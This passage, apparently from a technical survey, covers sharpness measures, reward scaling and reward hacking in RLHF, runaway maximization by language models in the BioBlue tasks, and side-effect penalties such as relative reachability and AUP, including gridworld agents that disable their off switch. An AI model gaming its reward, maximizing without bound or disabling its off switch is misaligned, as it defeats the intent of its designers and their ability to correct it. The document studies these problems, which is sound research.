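Several researchers responded by looking for measures that the rescaling doesn't change. Adaptive sharpness, from 2021, changes each weight in proportion to its size. Raising both weights in the example by 10% turns ab from 1 into 1.21 in every row, so the loss is always 0.044. Kristiadi and colleagues instead divide the curvature by the metric, so the result is the same under any reparametrization. They leave open what to do about different weights that compute the same function. These are also a problem for the Fisher metric. Moving from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1) doesn't change the network's outputs, so the move has a Fisher length of zero, but a proper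 metric can't give two different points a distance of zero. Large networks have very many directions that leave the outputs unchanged.

An invariant measure can still fail to predict how well a model performs on new data. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested one such measure, adaptive sharpness, on larger models and datasets than earlier studies had used. Among 56 image-recognition transformers, its correlation with the error on new images was close to zero or negative. Overall, sharpness was more closely related to training settings such as the learning rate than to performance on new data, and in several cases the sharper models did better on unfamiliar kinds of data.

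One possible explanation is that these measures were still not invariant enough. In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) point out that there are more ways to change a transformer's weights without changing its outputs than rescaling individual weights. Attention layers use two matrices only through their product, so we can multiply one by any invertible matrix and undo the change in the other. The paper's measure treats all equivalent weights as a single point and follows geodesics between these points. Adaptive sharpness is a first approximation to it. Da Silva and colleagues found that the more exact measure correlated strongly with generalization in transformers for both text and images.

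*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) reaches a less favourable conclusion about flatness. It compares ordinary training with training that uses common techniques for improving generalization, including sharpness-aware minimization, which was designed to find flat minima. By two measures that the layer-by-layer rescaling does not change, the networks trained with these techniques were often sharper, yet they generalized better. Flatness was associated with better generalization among the networks trained without the techniques, but not among those trained with both sharpness-aware minimization and altered copies of the training images. The paper suggests that sharpness reflects how complicated a function the network has learned, and that the task may require a complicated function. The objection about attention layers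 could apply to the results for transformers, but the same pattern appeared in older kinds of network without attention.

Work from 2026 still looks for a sound version of the original idea. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) accepts that sharpness depends on the parametrization, and combines sharpness with the overall size of the weights because a rescaling that lowers one often raises the other. The combination is more robust to rescaling, but not invariant. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) returns to the Fisher metric, and argues that earlier invariant measures lacked a theory of where training ends up.

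*Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) offers such a theory for networks that fit their training data exactly. As in *Hide & Seek*, all equivalent weights count as one point. If training with learning rate η and B examples per step is stable near a solution, the curvature there, summed over all directions, can't exceed 2B/η. Under further assumptions, low curvature implies that small changes in the input have small effects on the output, which limits the error on new data. In a test on a network with ten hidden units and 25 training examples, training was stable for 11 of the 27 combinations of η and B, and the curvature was within the limit in all 11.

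The theorem describes idealized training that takes its steps in the reduced space, whereas ordinary training works with the raw weights. Miyagawa also has to choose a metric for the reduced space. In the two-weight example, the reduced space contains only the product ab, so all three rows of the table become the same point. But if the right product is 3, the curvature at the minimum is 2 when we measure distance by the product and 18 when we measure it by the product's logarithm, and the network's symmetries give no reason to prefer either measure.

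## Reward scales and bounded targets in language models

Developers who train a language model on human judgements have to choose a scale for the reward, and the choice has measurable effects. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers ask people which of two answers to a prompt is better. They use these judgements to train a reward model, a network that scores answers, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The language model can learn to get high scores by exploiting the reward model's mistakes, a problem called reward hacking. To limit it, developers subtract a penalty from the reward when the language model moves away from its starting version.

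### What the penalty does to the scale

For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, π(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximize

E_π[r] − β · D(π‖π₀),

where D is the KL divergence, with natural logarithms, and β is the weight of the penalty. The best policy is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into β log Z − β · D(π‖π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best choice.

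Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: a dull one, a good one, and a strange one that the reward model badly overrates. The table uses β = 1.

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward, r | After training on r | After training on r/(r + 1) | Best of 4 samples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dull | 60% | 0 | 1.8% | 43.4% | 13.0% |
| Good | 39% | 2 | 8.7% | 54.9% | 83.1% |
| Strange | 1% | 8 | 89.5% | 1.8% | 3.9% |

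Both rewards rank the answers the same way, but one makes the strange answer dominate while the other hardly changes its probability. The last column shows best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from the starting model and returns the one with the highest reward. It uses only the ranking, so its results are the same for both rewards. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) relies on this to argue that a reward known only up to an increasing transformation is enough for picking good answers.

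Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change π*, because the constant cancels against Z. But multiplying every reward by a constant does change π*, because the rewards are weighed against the penalty, as they were against the cost of resources in the paperclip order. Doubling the rewards has the same effect as halving β, and would raise the probability of the strange answer to 99.98%.

The formula also implies that if all the rewards for a prompt lie within a range of width R, no answer can become more than exp(R/β) times as likely as it was under the starting model. This is because Z is at least exp(r/β), where r is the lowest reward. A quantilizer gives the same kind of guarantee, but here the limit depends on the penalty β as well as the range of rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible factor is about 2.7 if β is 1 and about 22,000 if β is 0.1.

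### Catastrophic Goodhart

With unbounded rewards, the penalty may not restrain the policy at all. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an answer and X is the reward model's error. Their results depend on how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than exp(−at) for every a > 0, and light-tailed otherwise.

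"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that if the rewards of the starting model's answers are heavy-tailed, some policy has an average reward as high as we like and a KL divergence from the starting model as close to zero as we like. To construct such a policy, we choose any constant c and raise the probability of rewards above a high threshold t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average, however high the threshold. The divergence shrinks toward zero as t grows, because extreme rewards aren't very improbable to begin with.

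The next table shows this construction, with c = 10, for two starting distributions. In the heavy-tailed one, the probability of a reward above t is 1/t², and in the light-tailed one it is exp(−t).

| Threshold, t | New probability of exceeding t | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.011 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 |

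In every row, the average reward rises from 2 to about 22 with the heavy tail and from 1 to about 11 with the light tail. With the heavy tail, the policy gets this increase with almost no penalty. The formula for π* also does not apply in this case, because Z is infinite for every β, so there is no best policy.

If the error X is heavy-tailed and the true value V is not, a policy can score highly while differing so little from the starting model that the average true value of its answers is practically unchanged. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. They also prove that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, lowering β raises the average true value without limit.

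Kwa and colleagues concede that the useless policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that training might find others. They also tested whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed rewards. They gave 30,000 random sequences of tokens (the units of text a model processes) to a small reward model based on Pythia 1.4B and to a larger one, Starling 7B-alpha. They also had Starling score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The small model's rewards looked approximately normal, and therefore light-tailed, as did Starling's rewards for Llama's texts. It was unclear whether Starling's rewards for the random sequences were heavy-tailed.

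Sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so the study also used an optimization method to search for high-reward sequences. A policy that produced the best sequence 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 from Llama but would gain less than 0.03 in average reward. The theorem describes policies that gain much more reward with much less divergence. But the search covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and light-tailed rewards only suggest that the errors are light-tailed too.

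The finding is hard to reconcile with a 2023 result from Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, who found that optimizing a reward model too far makes answers worse. The theorem for light tails rules this out. Kwa and colleagues think the answers probably get worse because the errors aren't independent of the true value. If they are right, the penalty can't be the whole reason RLHF works as well as it does.

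### What survives a change of scale

Whether a reward is heavy-tailed depends on its scale. If a reward exceeds t with probability 1/t², its logarithm exceeds t with probability exp(−2t), so the logarithm is light-tailed. Any bounded reward is also light-tailed, including every reward on a finite set of answers. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a real reward model effectively heavy-tailed if its values get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well.

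A designer can therefore avoid the first theorem's result by transforming the reward before averaging it. Kwa and colleagues consider an agent that maximizes σ(E[U]) minus the KL penalty, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) lies between 0 and 1. This caps the average but not the individual rewards. Very rare, enormous rewards can still raise the average with almost no KL penalty, so the best policies stay close to the starting model and are no more useful than it is. Maximizing E[σ(U)] would cap each reward at 1.

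The effect of a transformation on the error is harder to describe, because the true value V and the error X are added on the original scale. The logarithm of V + X isn't the sum of the logarithms of V and X, so an error that was independent of the true value on the original scale generally won't be on the new one. The reward model still ranks the answers in the same order.

Another of their theorems depends on the reward only through that order. Suppose we keep only the answers whose reward exceeds some threshold. If V and X are independent and X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, the average true value of the remaining answers approaches the starting average as the threshold rises. This happens because an answer with an extreme score is much more likely to have an extreme error than an extreme true value. Transforming the reward moves the threshold but selects the same answers, so no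 change of scale can make the top of this ranking informative about true value. A ceiling helps by giving extreme scores little advantage over good ones, so training doesn't concentrate on the highest-scoring answers.

Light tails don't guarantee an informative ranking either. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the true value has a standard normal distribution. Answers with a true value between −1 and 1 have a normal error with twice the spread, and the rest have no error. Almost all the highest scores then belong to answers in that range, because only those answers can get a large positive error. They give 0 as the limit of the average true value as the threshold rises. The limit is actually 1, because answers near the top of the range need a slightly smaller error to reach the threshold, but selecting harder can't raise the average beyond that.

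Capping rewards also has a drawback when extreme outcomes really occur. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent whose profits are heavy-tailed. If its designers cap the reward, the agent has no incentive to account for huge gains or losses. In Atari games, by contrast, researchers routinely clip score changes to between −1 and 1 without ill effects.

### Where the reward's units come from

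Developers usually fit reward models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which sets the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to y₀ to σ(r(y₁) − r(y₀)). A difference in reward is therefore the log-odds of a preference. The data fix the unit of the reward but not its zero, since adding the same number to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the differences.

When the reward is the log-odds that people prefer an answer, a tiny improvement that everyone notices raises it more than a big improvement that people disagree about. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal et al., 2024) shows how this distorts training. If one answer beats an already good reference answer 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time, a person would see little difference between the two. Yet with β = 1, training on the raw reward multiplies the odds of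 the second answer relative to the first by about 10.

Their remedy starts from a definition of the goal. They call an answer good if people would prefer it to the reference, and they want the trained model to behave like the starting model would if we kept only its good answers. By Bayes' rule, each answer's probability should then be proportional to π₀(y) times the probability that y is good. Comparing this with the formula for π* at β = 1, the reward has to be the logarithm of that probability:

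u(y) = log σ(r(y) − r_ref),

where r_ref is the reward of the reference answer. This transformed reward has a ceiling of 0 but no floor. It rises almost in proportion to r for poor answers and flattens out for good ones, and it multiplies the odds in the example by only 1.01.

Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be helpful and, separately, to be harmless. They used the 85th percentile of the starting model's rewards as the reference for helpfulness, and a refusal such as "I can't answer that" as the reference for harmlessness. They varied the weight of the penalty for diverging from the starting model and used two other models to judge the results. At every level of divergence, training on the transformed reward gave a higher win rate than training on the raw reward. Training on the raw reward also led to more shortcuts, such as formatting answers as lists or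 telling people to see a therapist.

Subtracting only the reference reward, without applying the log-sigmoid function, didn't change performance. This follows from the formula for π*, in which subtracting a constant for each prompt has no effect. Applying the function without subtracting the reference reward gave worse results than using the raw reward. The function bends at a particular value, and without a reference that value is arbitrary.

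Transformations matter even for best-of-N sampling if the reward combines several scores. Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while another has 45% and 99%. If the rewards are raw log-odds, both answers total 4.39 and tie. If each reward is instead transformed into the logarithm of the chance, adding the rewards ranks answers by the product of their chances, and the first answer wins because its product is 0.81 and the second's is 0.45. Using the product as the chance of beating the reference on both counts assumes that the two judgements are independent.

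### Experiments with ceilings

In *ODIN* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues clipped every reward to lie between −c and c. A well-chosen c improved the results, but c = 1 was too tight and hindered learning. With clipping, changing the weight of the KL penalty made little difference. They concluded that clipping works only with careful tuning.

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025, since revised), Fu, Zhao and colleagues more systematically compared ways of transforming the reward. They trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. In one experiment, raising the KL coefficient, β, from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the reward but increased the win rate against the starting model. Capping the reward, for instance at 5, had a similar effect, and lower caps helped more.

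"Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF" proposes that the reward should be bounded and should rise quickly at first, then level off. Its method, Preference as Reward, uses σ(r − r_ref) as the reward. This is the probability, according to the reward model, that a person would prefer the answer to one from the starting model. The table gives some of the results after one pass through the training data. The win rates are against the starting model, so 50% means no improvement. Another language model judged the answers, and the win rates are adjusted for length.

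| Reward used in training | Ceiling | Win rate | Score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw reward, r | None | 0.1% | 1.9 |
| r minus its running mean, divided by its running standard deviation | None | 0.03% | 1.5 |
| r clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | Moves with the mean | 0% | 1.3 |
| r rescaled so that the lowest and highest values so far are 0 and 1 | 1 | 67.0% | 4.9 |
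| Wang and colleagues' log σ(r − r_ref) | 0 | 47.6% | 4.8 |
| σ(r − r_ref) | 1 | 70.8% | 5.1 |

The starting model scored 4.6 on MT-Bench, so the first three methods made it much worse. A model trained on the raw reward produced technical-sounding nonsense when asked to prepare slides about chip design in aerospace. Clipping failed even though it limits the reward at any moment, probably because the limit rises whenever the average does.

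The fourth row complicates the case for ceilings. At any moment, rescaling by the lowest and highest values is a positive affine transformation. It affects π* mainly by shrinking the unit of reward, which gives the fixed penalty more weight. The second method also only shifts and rescales the reward, but it divides by the standard deviation, which is usually several times smaller than the full range. The sigmoid shrinks the unit too, since its slope is never more than 1/4. The table therefore can't separate the benefit of a ceiling from that of a stronger penalty. Wang and colleagues' comparison at equal divergence is better evidence that the shape of the reward also matters.

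A ceiling on the reward isn't enough to prevent reward hacking either. Fu and colleagues tried a sigmoid shifted to the right, which still lies between 0 and 1 but rises slowly at first and then abruptly. The model learned slowly and later began to hack the reward.

Part of the benefit may come from more stable training rather than from a change in the best policy. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards, and Fu and colleagues think very large rewards make its predictions unstable. They prove that if every reward lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the total is at most 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. With their value of 0.999, the limit is a million, so the theorem doesn't explain much. The transformation made less difference with GRPO, an algorithm without a critic, which is better evidence for their explanation.

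They repeated the comparison on a second dataset with four base models. With PPO and the raw reward, the win rate of Gemma2-9B fell to zero and that of Llama3.1-8B collapsed, while the sigmoid kept both stable. Qwen3-4B-Base didn't collapse with either reward, and with GRPO it did slightly better on the raw one, at 84% against 81%. On Llama3.1-8B, GRPO led to reward hacking with both rewards, but the win rate ended higher with the sigmoid, at about 62% against 52%. Two of the researchers checked 200 of the automatic judgements and agreed with about three quarters of them, roughly as often as they agreed with each other.

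Fu and colleagues acknowledge that their method hardly improves the best model reached during training. Its main advantage is that developers don't have to stop training at exactly the right moment. The reward model's estimates may explain this. They tracked the actual win rate up to about 0.8, but above that, a higher estimate was a poor guide to quality. A ceiling is useful here because this reward model's high scores are unreliable, which might not be true of an accurate one.

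### Calibrated rewards and better rankings

*InfAlign* (2024) also removes the dependence on the reward's scale altogether, by replacing each reward with a calibrated reward, the proportion of the starting model's answers that score no higher. In the example with three answers, the calibrated rewards are 0.60, 0.99 and 1, and they would be the same after any increasing transformation of r. With β = 0.1, training on them gives the good answer a probability of 94.4% and the strange one 2.7%. The strange answer's calibrated reward can be only slightly higher than the good one's, because the good answer already scores at least as high as 99% of the starting model's answers. Like optimization power, the calibrated reward measures rarity under a default distribution, in this case the starting model's.

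The designer still has to decide how much an improvement from the 90th percentile to the 99th is worth. *InfAlign* bases that decision on how people will use the model. If they will take the first answer, the calibrated reward is the right choice. If they will draw several answers and keep the best, or get the worst of several, a further transformation of the calibrated reward adapts training to that procedure. The paper also reports that calibration reduces reward hacking.

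Neither calibration nor a ceiling corrects the reward model's ranking of answers. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, change the ranking by repeatedly picking the answers that the reward model scores highest in best-of-N sampling and training it to score them lower, while still requiring it to fit the human judgements. On a task of summarizing online posts, this raised the win rate of best-of-N sampling against human summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. They then trained a model with PPO on the new reward without a KL penalty. It moved far from the starting model and still performed well, so a large divergence isn't harmful in itself.

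*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) keeps the penalty but applies it only where the reward looks untrustworthy. The method ranks the outputs in a batch by the main reward and by two other reward models, then penalizes an output if the main reward ranks it much higher than the other two do on average. Penalizing only about 10% of outputs was enough to prevent reward hacking. The test uses only ranks, so rescaling any of the reward models wouldn't affect it, although the training that follows still depends on the scale. The experiments were on image generators, and the method may not work as well for text.

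### Target ranges over long runs

All these experiments change the reward used in training. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) instead gave already trained language models a bounded objective in words and tested whether the models kept to it. The study follows Pihlakas's argument, discussed earlier, for goals with a set point.

In the simplest task, the model had to keep one quantity close to a target while random changes pushed it up or down. The second task had two independent quantities, each with its own target. In the third, the model harvested two goods, with a limit on the total per step, and each additional unit of a good was worth less the more of it the model had. In the fourth, it had to harvest a renewable resource without depleting it. After every step, the model received the new state and a reward in text. For any quantity with a target, too much lowered the reward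 just as too little did. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku each did every task ten times, for 100 steps per run.

Both models mostly managed a single target. With two, they often did well for a while and then began to increase one quantity without limit. In one run, GPT-4o mini added 15, then 20, then 25 units to a quantity already about 300 above its target. By step 99 it was adding 325 at a time and the quantity was almost 11,000 units above the target, though the random changes were only a few units per step. In the harvesting task, Claude 3.5 Haiku started with a balanced mixture, but in one run it took only the first good from step 11 to the end. A hint to balance the goods helped, but some runs still failed.

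The paper gives examples of failed runs instead of failure rates, and some runs succeeded to the end. In a post about the work, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain that averages would hide the pattern because runs fail at different steps, and runs that favour one quantity cancel out runs that favour the other. That is a good reason not to average the quantities, but the failed runs could still be counted. With ten runs per model and task, the count would be imprecise. Both models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, so the results may not apply to newer systems.

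Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models default to unbounded maximization, perhaps because developers add up rewards for different goals linearly. They also suggest that a model may copy the pattern of its recent actions. The second explanation fits the run above well, since 15, 20, 25 is an easy sequence to continue. Showing a model the same state without its action history could distinguish the two explanations. A maximizer would still add more, while a model that was only continuing a pattern would have nothing to continue.

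Under either explanation, the behaviour was unbounded even though the task included a bound. A network trained on a capped reward also needn't have a bounded objective of its own. The training experiments measure how a reward, a penalty and an algorithm together change a model's answers. Testing whether the resulting model has a bounded objective would require the long-odds gambles described earlier.

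## Whether a small impact can be defined without choosing coordinates

A ceiling on reward limits what an agent can gain from its task, but it does not penalize the damage the agent does elsewhere. An agent with a bounded reward for filling an order of 100 paperclips might still drain a town's reservoir to make success slightly more certain. An impact measure is a penalty, subtracted from the reward, that grows with how much the agent has changed the world. The designer hopes that the agent will then do its task and leave everything else alone. If this worked, nobody would have to list every kind of damage in advance.

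The simplest impact measure is the distance between the state the agent causes and a baseline state, such as the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. Suppose two plans fill the order equally well. Plan A lowers the reservoir by 0.5 metres and warms the river by 1 °C. Plan B lowers the reservoir by 0.1 metres and warms the river by 3 °C. The table gives each plan's straight-line distance from the baseline.

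| How we record the state | Plan A | Plan B | Lower impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level in metres, temperature in °C | 1.12 | 3.00 | A |
| Level in centimetres, temperature in °C | 50.01 | 10.44 | B |
| Level in metres at 40 gauges, temperature in °C at one | 3.32 | 3.07 | B |

The ranking depends on the units and on how many of the variables measure the reservoir. Dividing each change by the variable's usual variation would remove the dependence on units. But the reservoir would still be counted 40 times, once per gauge, and a variable that normally hardly moves would get a very large weight whether or not anyone cares about it.

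### Chosen features of the world

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, let the designers choose the variables but ask for millions or even billions of them. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. An AI that took over the world would probably disturb some of these, whatever its goal. The AI maximizes

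U = u − μR,

where u is its task utility, R is the impact and μ is the weight of the penalty. Let X be the event that the AI gets switched on, and ¬X the event that a fault keeps it off. One of their formulas for the impact is

R = max |P(v | X) − P(v | ¬X)|,

where v is a complete list of feature values, sorted into bins, and the maximum is over all such lists. Two worlds with the same list count as the same world. Without this step, KL divergence, which served earlier as a measure of disturbance, would be infinite, because a world that contains the running AI has zero probability if the AI stays off.

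R compares probabilities, so changing units has no effect as long as we convert the bins too. But R still depends on which features and bins we choose. Suppose the AI makes a share price close at 109 instead of 101. If the bins start at 100, the impact is 0 when they are 10 wide and 1 when they are 5 wide.

Taking the maximum also defeats the purpose of a long list. Suppose fair coins would otherwise decide 100 features, and the AI seizes control of 50 of them. Each list that is still possible then has probability 2⁻⁵⁰ instead of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so R is only about 10⁻¹⁵. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer formulas might work. For example, half the sum of all the differences would be almost exactly 1 here.

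They want u to be bounded above and R not to be, so that no gain in the task can outweigh a large impact, as with the earlier penalty on resources. But this R never exceeds 1, so the penalty works only if μ is large compared with the upper bound on u.

### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure lost options instead of changed features. A broken vase matters, on this view, because the agent can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole. Let reach(s, x) be the highest expected value of γᴺ that the agent can achieve, where N is the number of steps it takes to get from state s to state x and γ is slightly less than 1. If γ is exactly 1, reach(s, x) is the best chance of ever getting to x. The impact of being in state s instead of the baseline state b is the average loss over all states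 x:

d(s, b) = (1/number of states) · Σ max(reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0).

With two vases, there are four states. Breaking one vase makes two of them unreachable, so the penalty is 1/2 with γ = 1, and breaking both raises it to 3/4. A cruder measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline. It equals 1 in both cases, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to avoid breaking the other.

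The choice of baseline also matters. If the agent compares the world with its starting state, it has a reason to take a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a diner can eat it. If it compares the world with one in which it never acted, it may rescue a vase from the belt, collect the reward and then put the vase back to break, since the vase would have broken without it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that step, and simulate what follows to catch delayed effects. But if the agent is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing leads to a crash, so it could spill coffee in the car without a penalty because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

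Relative reachability depends only on which states lead to which others and how quickly, so renaming the states, for instance by switching from metres to centimetres, doesn't change the penalty. The penalty does change when states are split. Suppose we also record which of ten directions the second vase faces, and the agent can turn it freely while it is whole. There are now 22 states: the first vase is whole or broken, and the second is broken or faces one of ten ways. Breaking the first vase still makes half the states unreachable, but breaking the second makes 20 of the 22 unreachable. The penalty for breaking the second vase therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.91, although only our description of the vases has changed.

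Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states, since people value some more than others, and learning the weights from human feedback. Weights would solve the ten-directions problem if we divided each old state's weight among its parts. They serve the same purpose here as the default distribution did in measuring rarity, and someone has to supply them.

In a large world, the agent may never get back to exactly the same state, so another version of the measure gives partial credit for getting close. A state at distance δ from its target gets credit exp(−δ). If the closest the agent can get is 1 metre away, the credit is 0.37 with δ in metres and about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ with δ in centimetres, so the measure again depends on the choice of units.

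### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions besides its main one. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most auxiliary reward of kind i that the agent could expect if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that reward. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty and the agent's total reward are

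penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

total(s, a) = reward(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a)/scale(s).

The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its off switch becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would permit that. Relative reachability, which in its original form counts only losses, corresponds to having a separate auxiliary goal of reaching each state.

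Renaming the states does not change the penalty in attainable utility preservation (AUP) if the auxiliary rewards keep their values under the new names. Turner and colleagues also divide the penalty by a scale so that it does not depend on the arbitrary size of those rewards. They prove that if the scale is itself a penalty, such as the penalty for some mild action, applying the same positive affine transformation to all the auxiliary rewards leaves the scaled penalty unchanged.

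In their experiments, though, the scale was the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅), so adding a constant to the auxiliary rewards changes the penalty. With their discount factor of 0.996, adding 1 to every auxiliary reward in an endless task adds 250 to every Q. If each Q was 125 before, the scale triples, and the penalty for the same action falls to a third of what it was.

Even the better choice of scale works only if the rewards for all the goals are rescaled by the same factor. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, one for the reservoir and one for the river. Plan A changes the agent's ability to achieve the reservoir goal by 5 and the river goal by 1, while plan B changes them by 1 and 3. The totals are 6 and 4, so plan B has the lower impact. If we multiply the rewards for the river goal by ten, the totals become 15 and 31, and plan A has the lower impact, even though an agent pursuing only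 the river goal would behave exactly as before. Switching between metres and centimetres caused the same kind of reversal for physical variables.

### Experiments in small worlds

Researchers first tested these penalties in gridworlds, which are simple games on a small board. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents in three of them with different baselines and measures, averaging over 20 runs. With the starting state as the baseline, agents took the diner's sushi under both relative reachability and the attainable-utility measure. With the stepwise baseline, agents under either measure avoided the bad behaviour in all three worlds. The cruder measure failed with every baseline in a world where the agent had to avoid pushing a box into a corner.

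For each penalty, the researchers tried eight weights and kept the one that scored best on the designers' true preferences, which the agent couldn't observe. The tuning therefore depended on human values, even though the formula didn't include any.

Turner and colleagues used five gridworlds and drew 30 auxiliary reward functions at random for each trial, giving every state a reward between 0 and 1.

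| Behaviour to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability, compared with never acting | AUP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling the off switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back to break | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

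The AUP agent in the table planned ahead with a perfect model of its world. A version without a model disabled the off switch. Turner and colleagues attribute AUP's advantage to its baseline and its penalty on gains, and expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests with the same two changes. The table therefore isn't evidence that measuring impact by goals works better than measuring it by states.

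As few as five random auxiliary goals prevented side effects in the crate world. Turner and colleagues take this as a sign that the ability to achieve one goal usually goes together with the ability to achieve others. If so, the exact choice of goals matters less than the reservoir example suggests. But the gridworld's designers included only a crate, a few walls and an agent, so a random goal could be about little besides the objects they cared about.

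Wainwright and Eckersley introduced a harder test, SafeLife, in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). They built it on Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours. They judged that impact measures needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli trained AUP agents on four SafeLife tasks with a single auxiliary goal. The agent explored at random for 100,000 steps, a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, and that number became the auxiliary reward.

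The side-effect score was the distance between the final arrangement of green cells and the arrangement that would have arisen without the agent. Neither the main reward nor the AUP penalty had a term for green cells. The table compares AUP with PPO, the same learning algorithm without a penalty.

| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Main reward compared with PPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building patterns in a static world | 28% | Higher |
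| The same, with more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Building patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Removing red cells in a static world | About 75% | Similar |

In two of the static worlds, a plain penalty on the number of cells that differed from the starting state prevented more side effects than AUP did, because the agent was the only source of change there. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered and usually earned no reward.

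The penalty's effect also depended on the source of the auxiliary goal. When Turner and colleagues replaced the trained network with a random projection of the screen, the penalty did little in the static worlds but removed 48% of side effects in the random one. Raising the penalty's weight far enough made the agent stop moving. The side-effect score was a distance between world states in one feature, the green cells, so the experiment tested whether AUP protects a feature its designers had chosen beforehand.

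### Later work, from 2025 and 2026

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) extends attainable utility preservation (AUP) to agents that can't observe the whole state. The penalty is the average change in the expected value of k auxiliary functions, computed from the agent's beliefs before and after it acts. Avoiding this penalty ranks below obeying humans, preserving the off switch and telling the truth, but above the task. Fixed weights can enforce this order only because the task reward has a known bound.

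Nayebi requires each auxiliary function to lie between 0 and 1, which rules out multiplying one by ten but still allows other transformations. For example, replacing an auxiliary function w with w² preserves its range and its ordering of states. Rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 0.9 are both 0.40 under w, but they become 0.24 and 0.56 under w². The proofs require the auxiliary functions to be diverse but don't specify which ones to use.

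Another line of work measures the effect on a person instead of on the agent. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) studies how an assistant can reduce a bystander's empowerment, which is roughly how much the bystander's actions influence what happens next. Turner and colleagues had rejected the agent's own empowerment as an impact measure because it is too sensitive to how we encode actions. In a simplified version of the problem, someone presses one of two buttons at random, one for left and one for right, and their choice of direction carries 1 bit. Adding two more buttons that also mean left reduces this to 0.81 bits.

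*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers working with language models have mostly looked at side effects when evaluating agents, not when training them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task came with a list of the changes the user had authorized. Any other change, apart from routine bookkeeping, counted as collateral damage.

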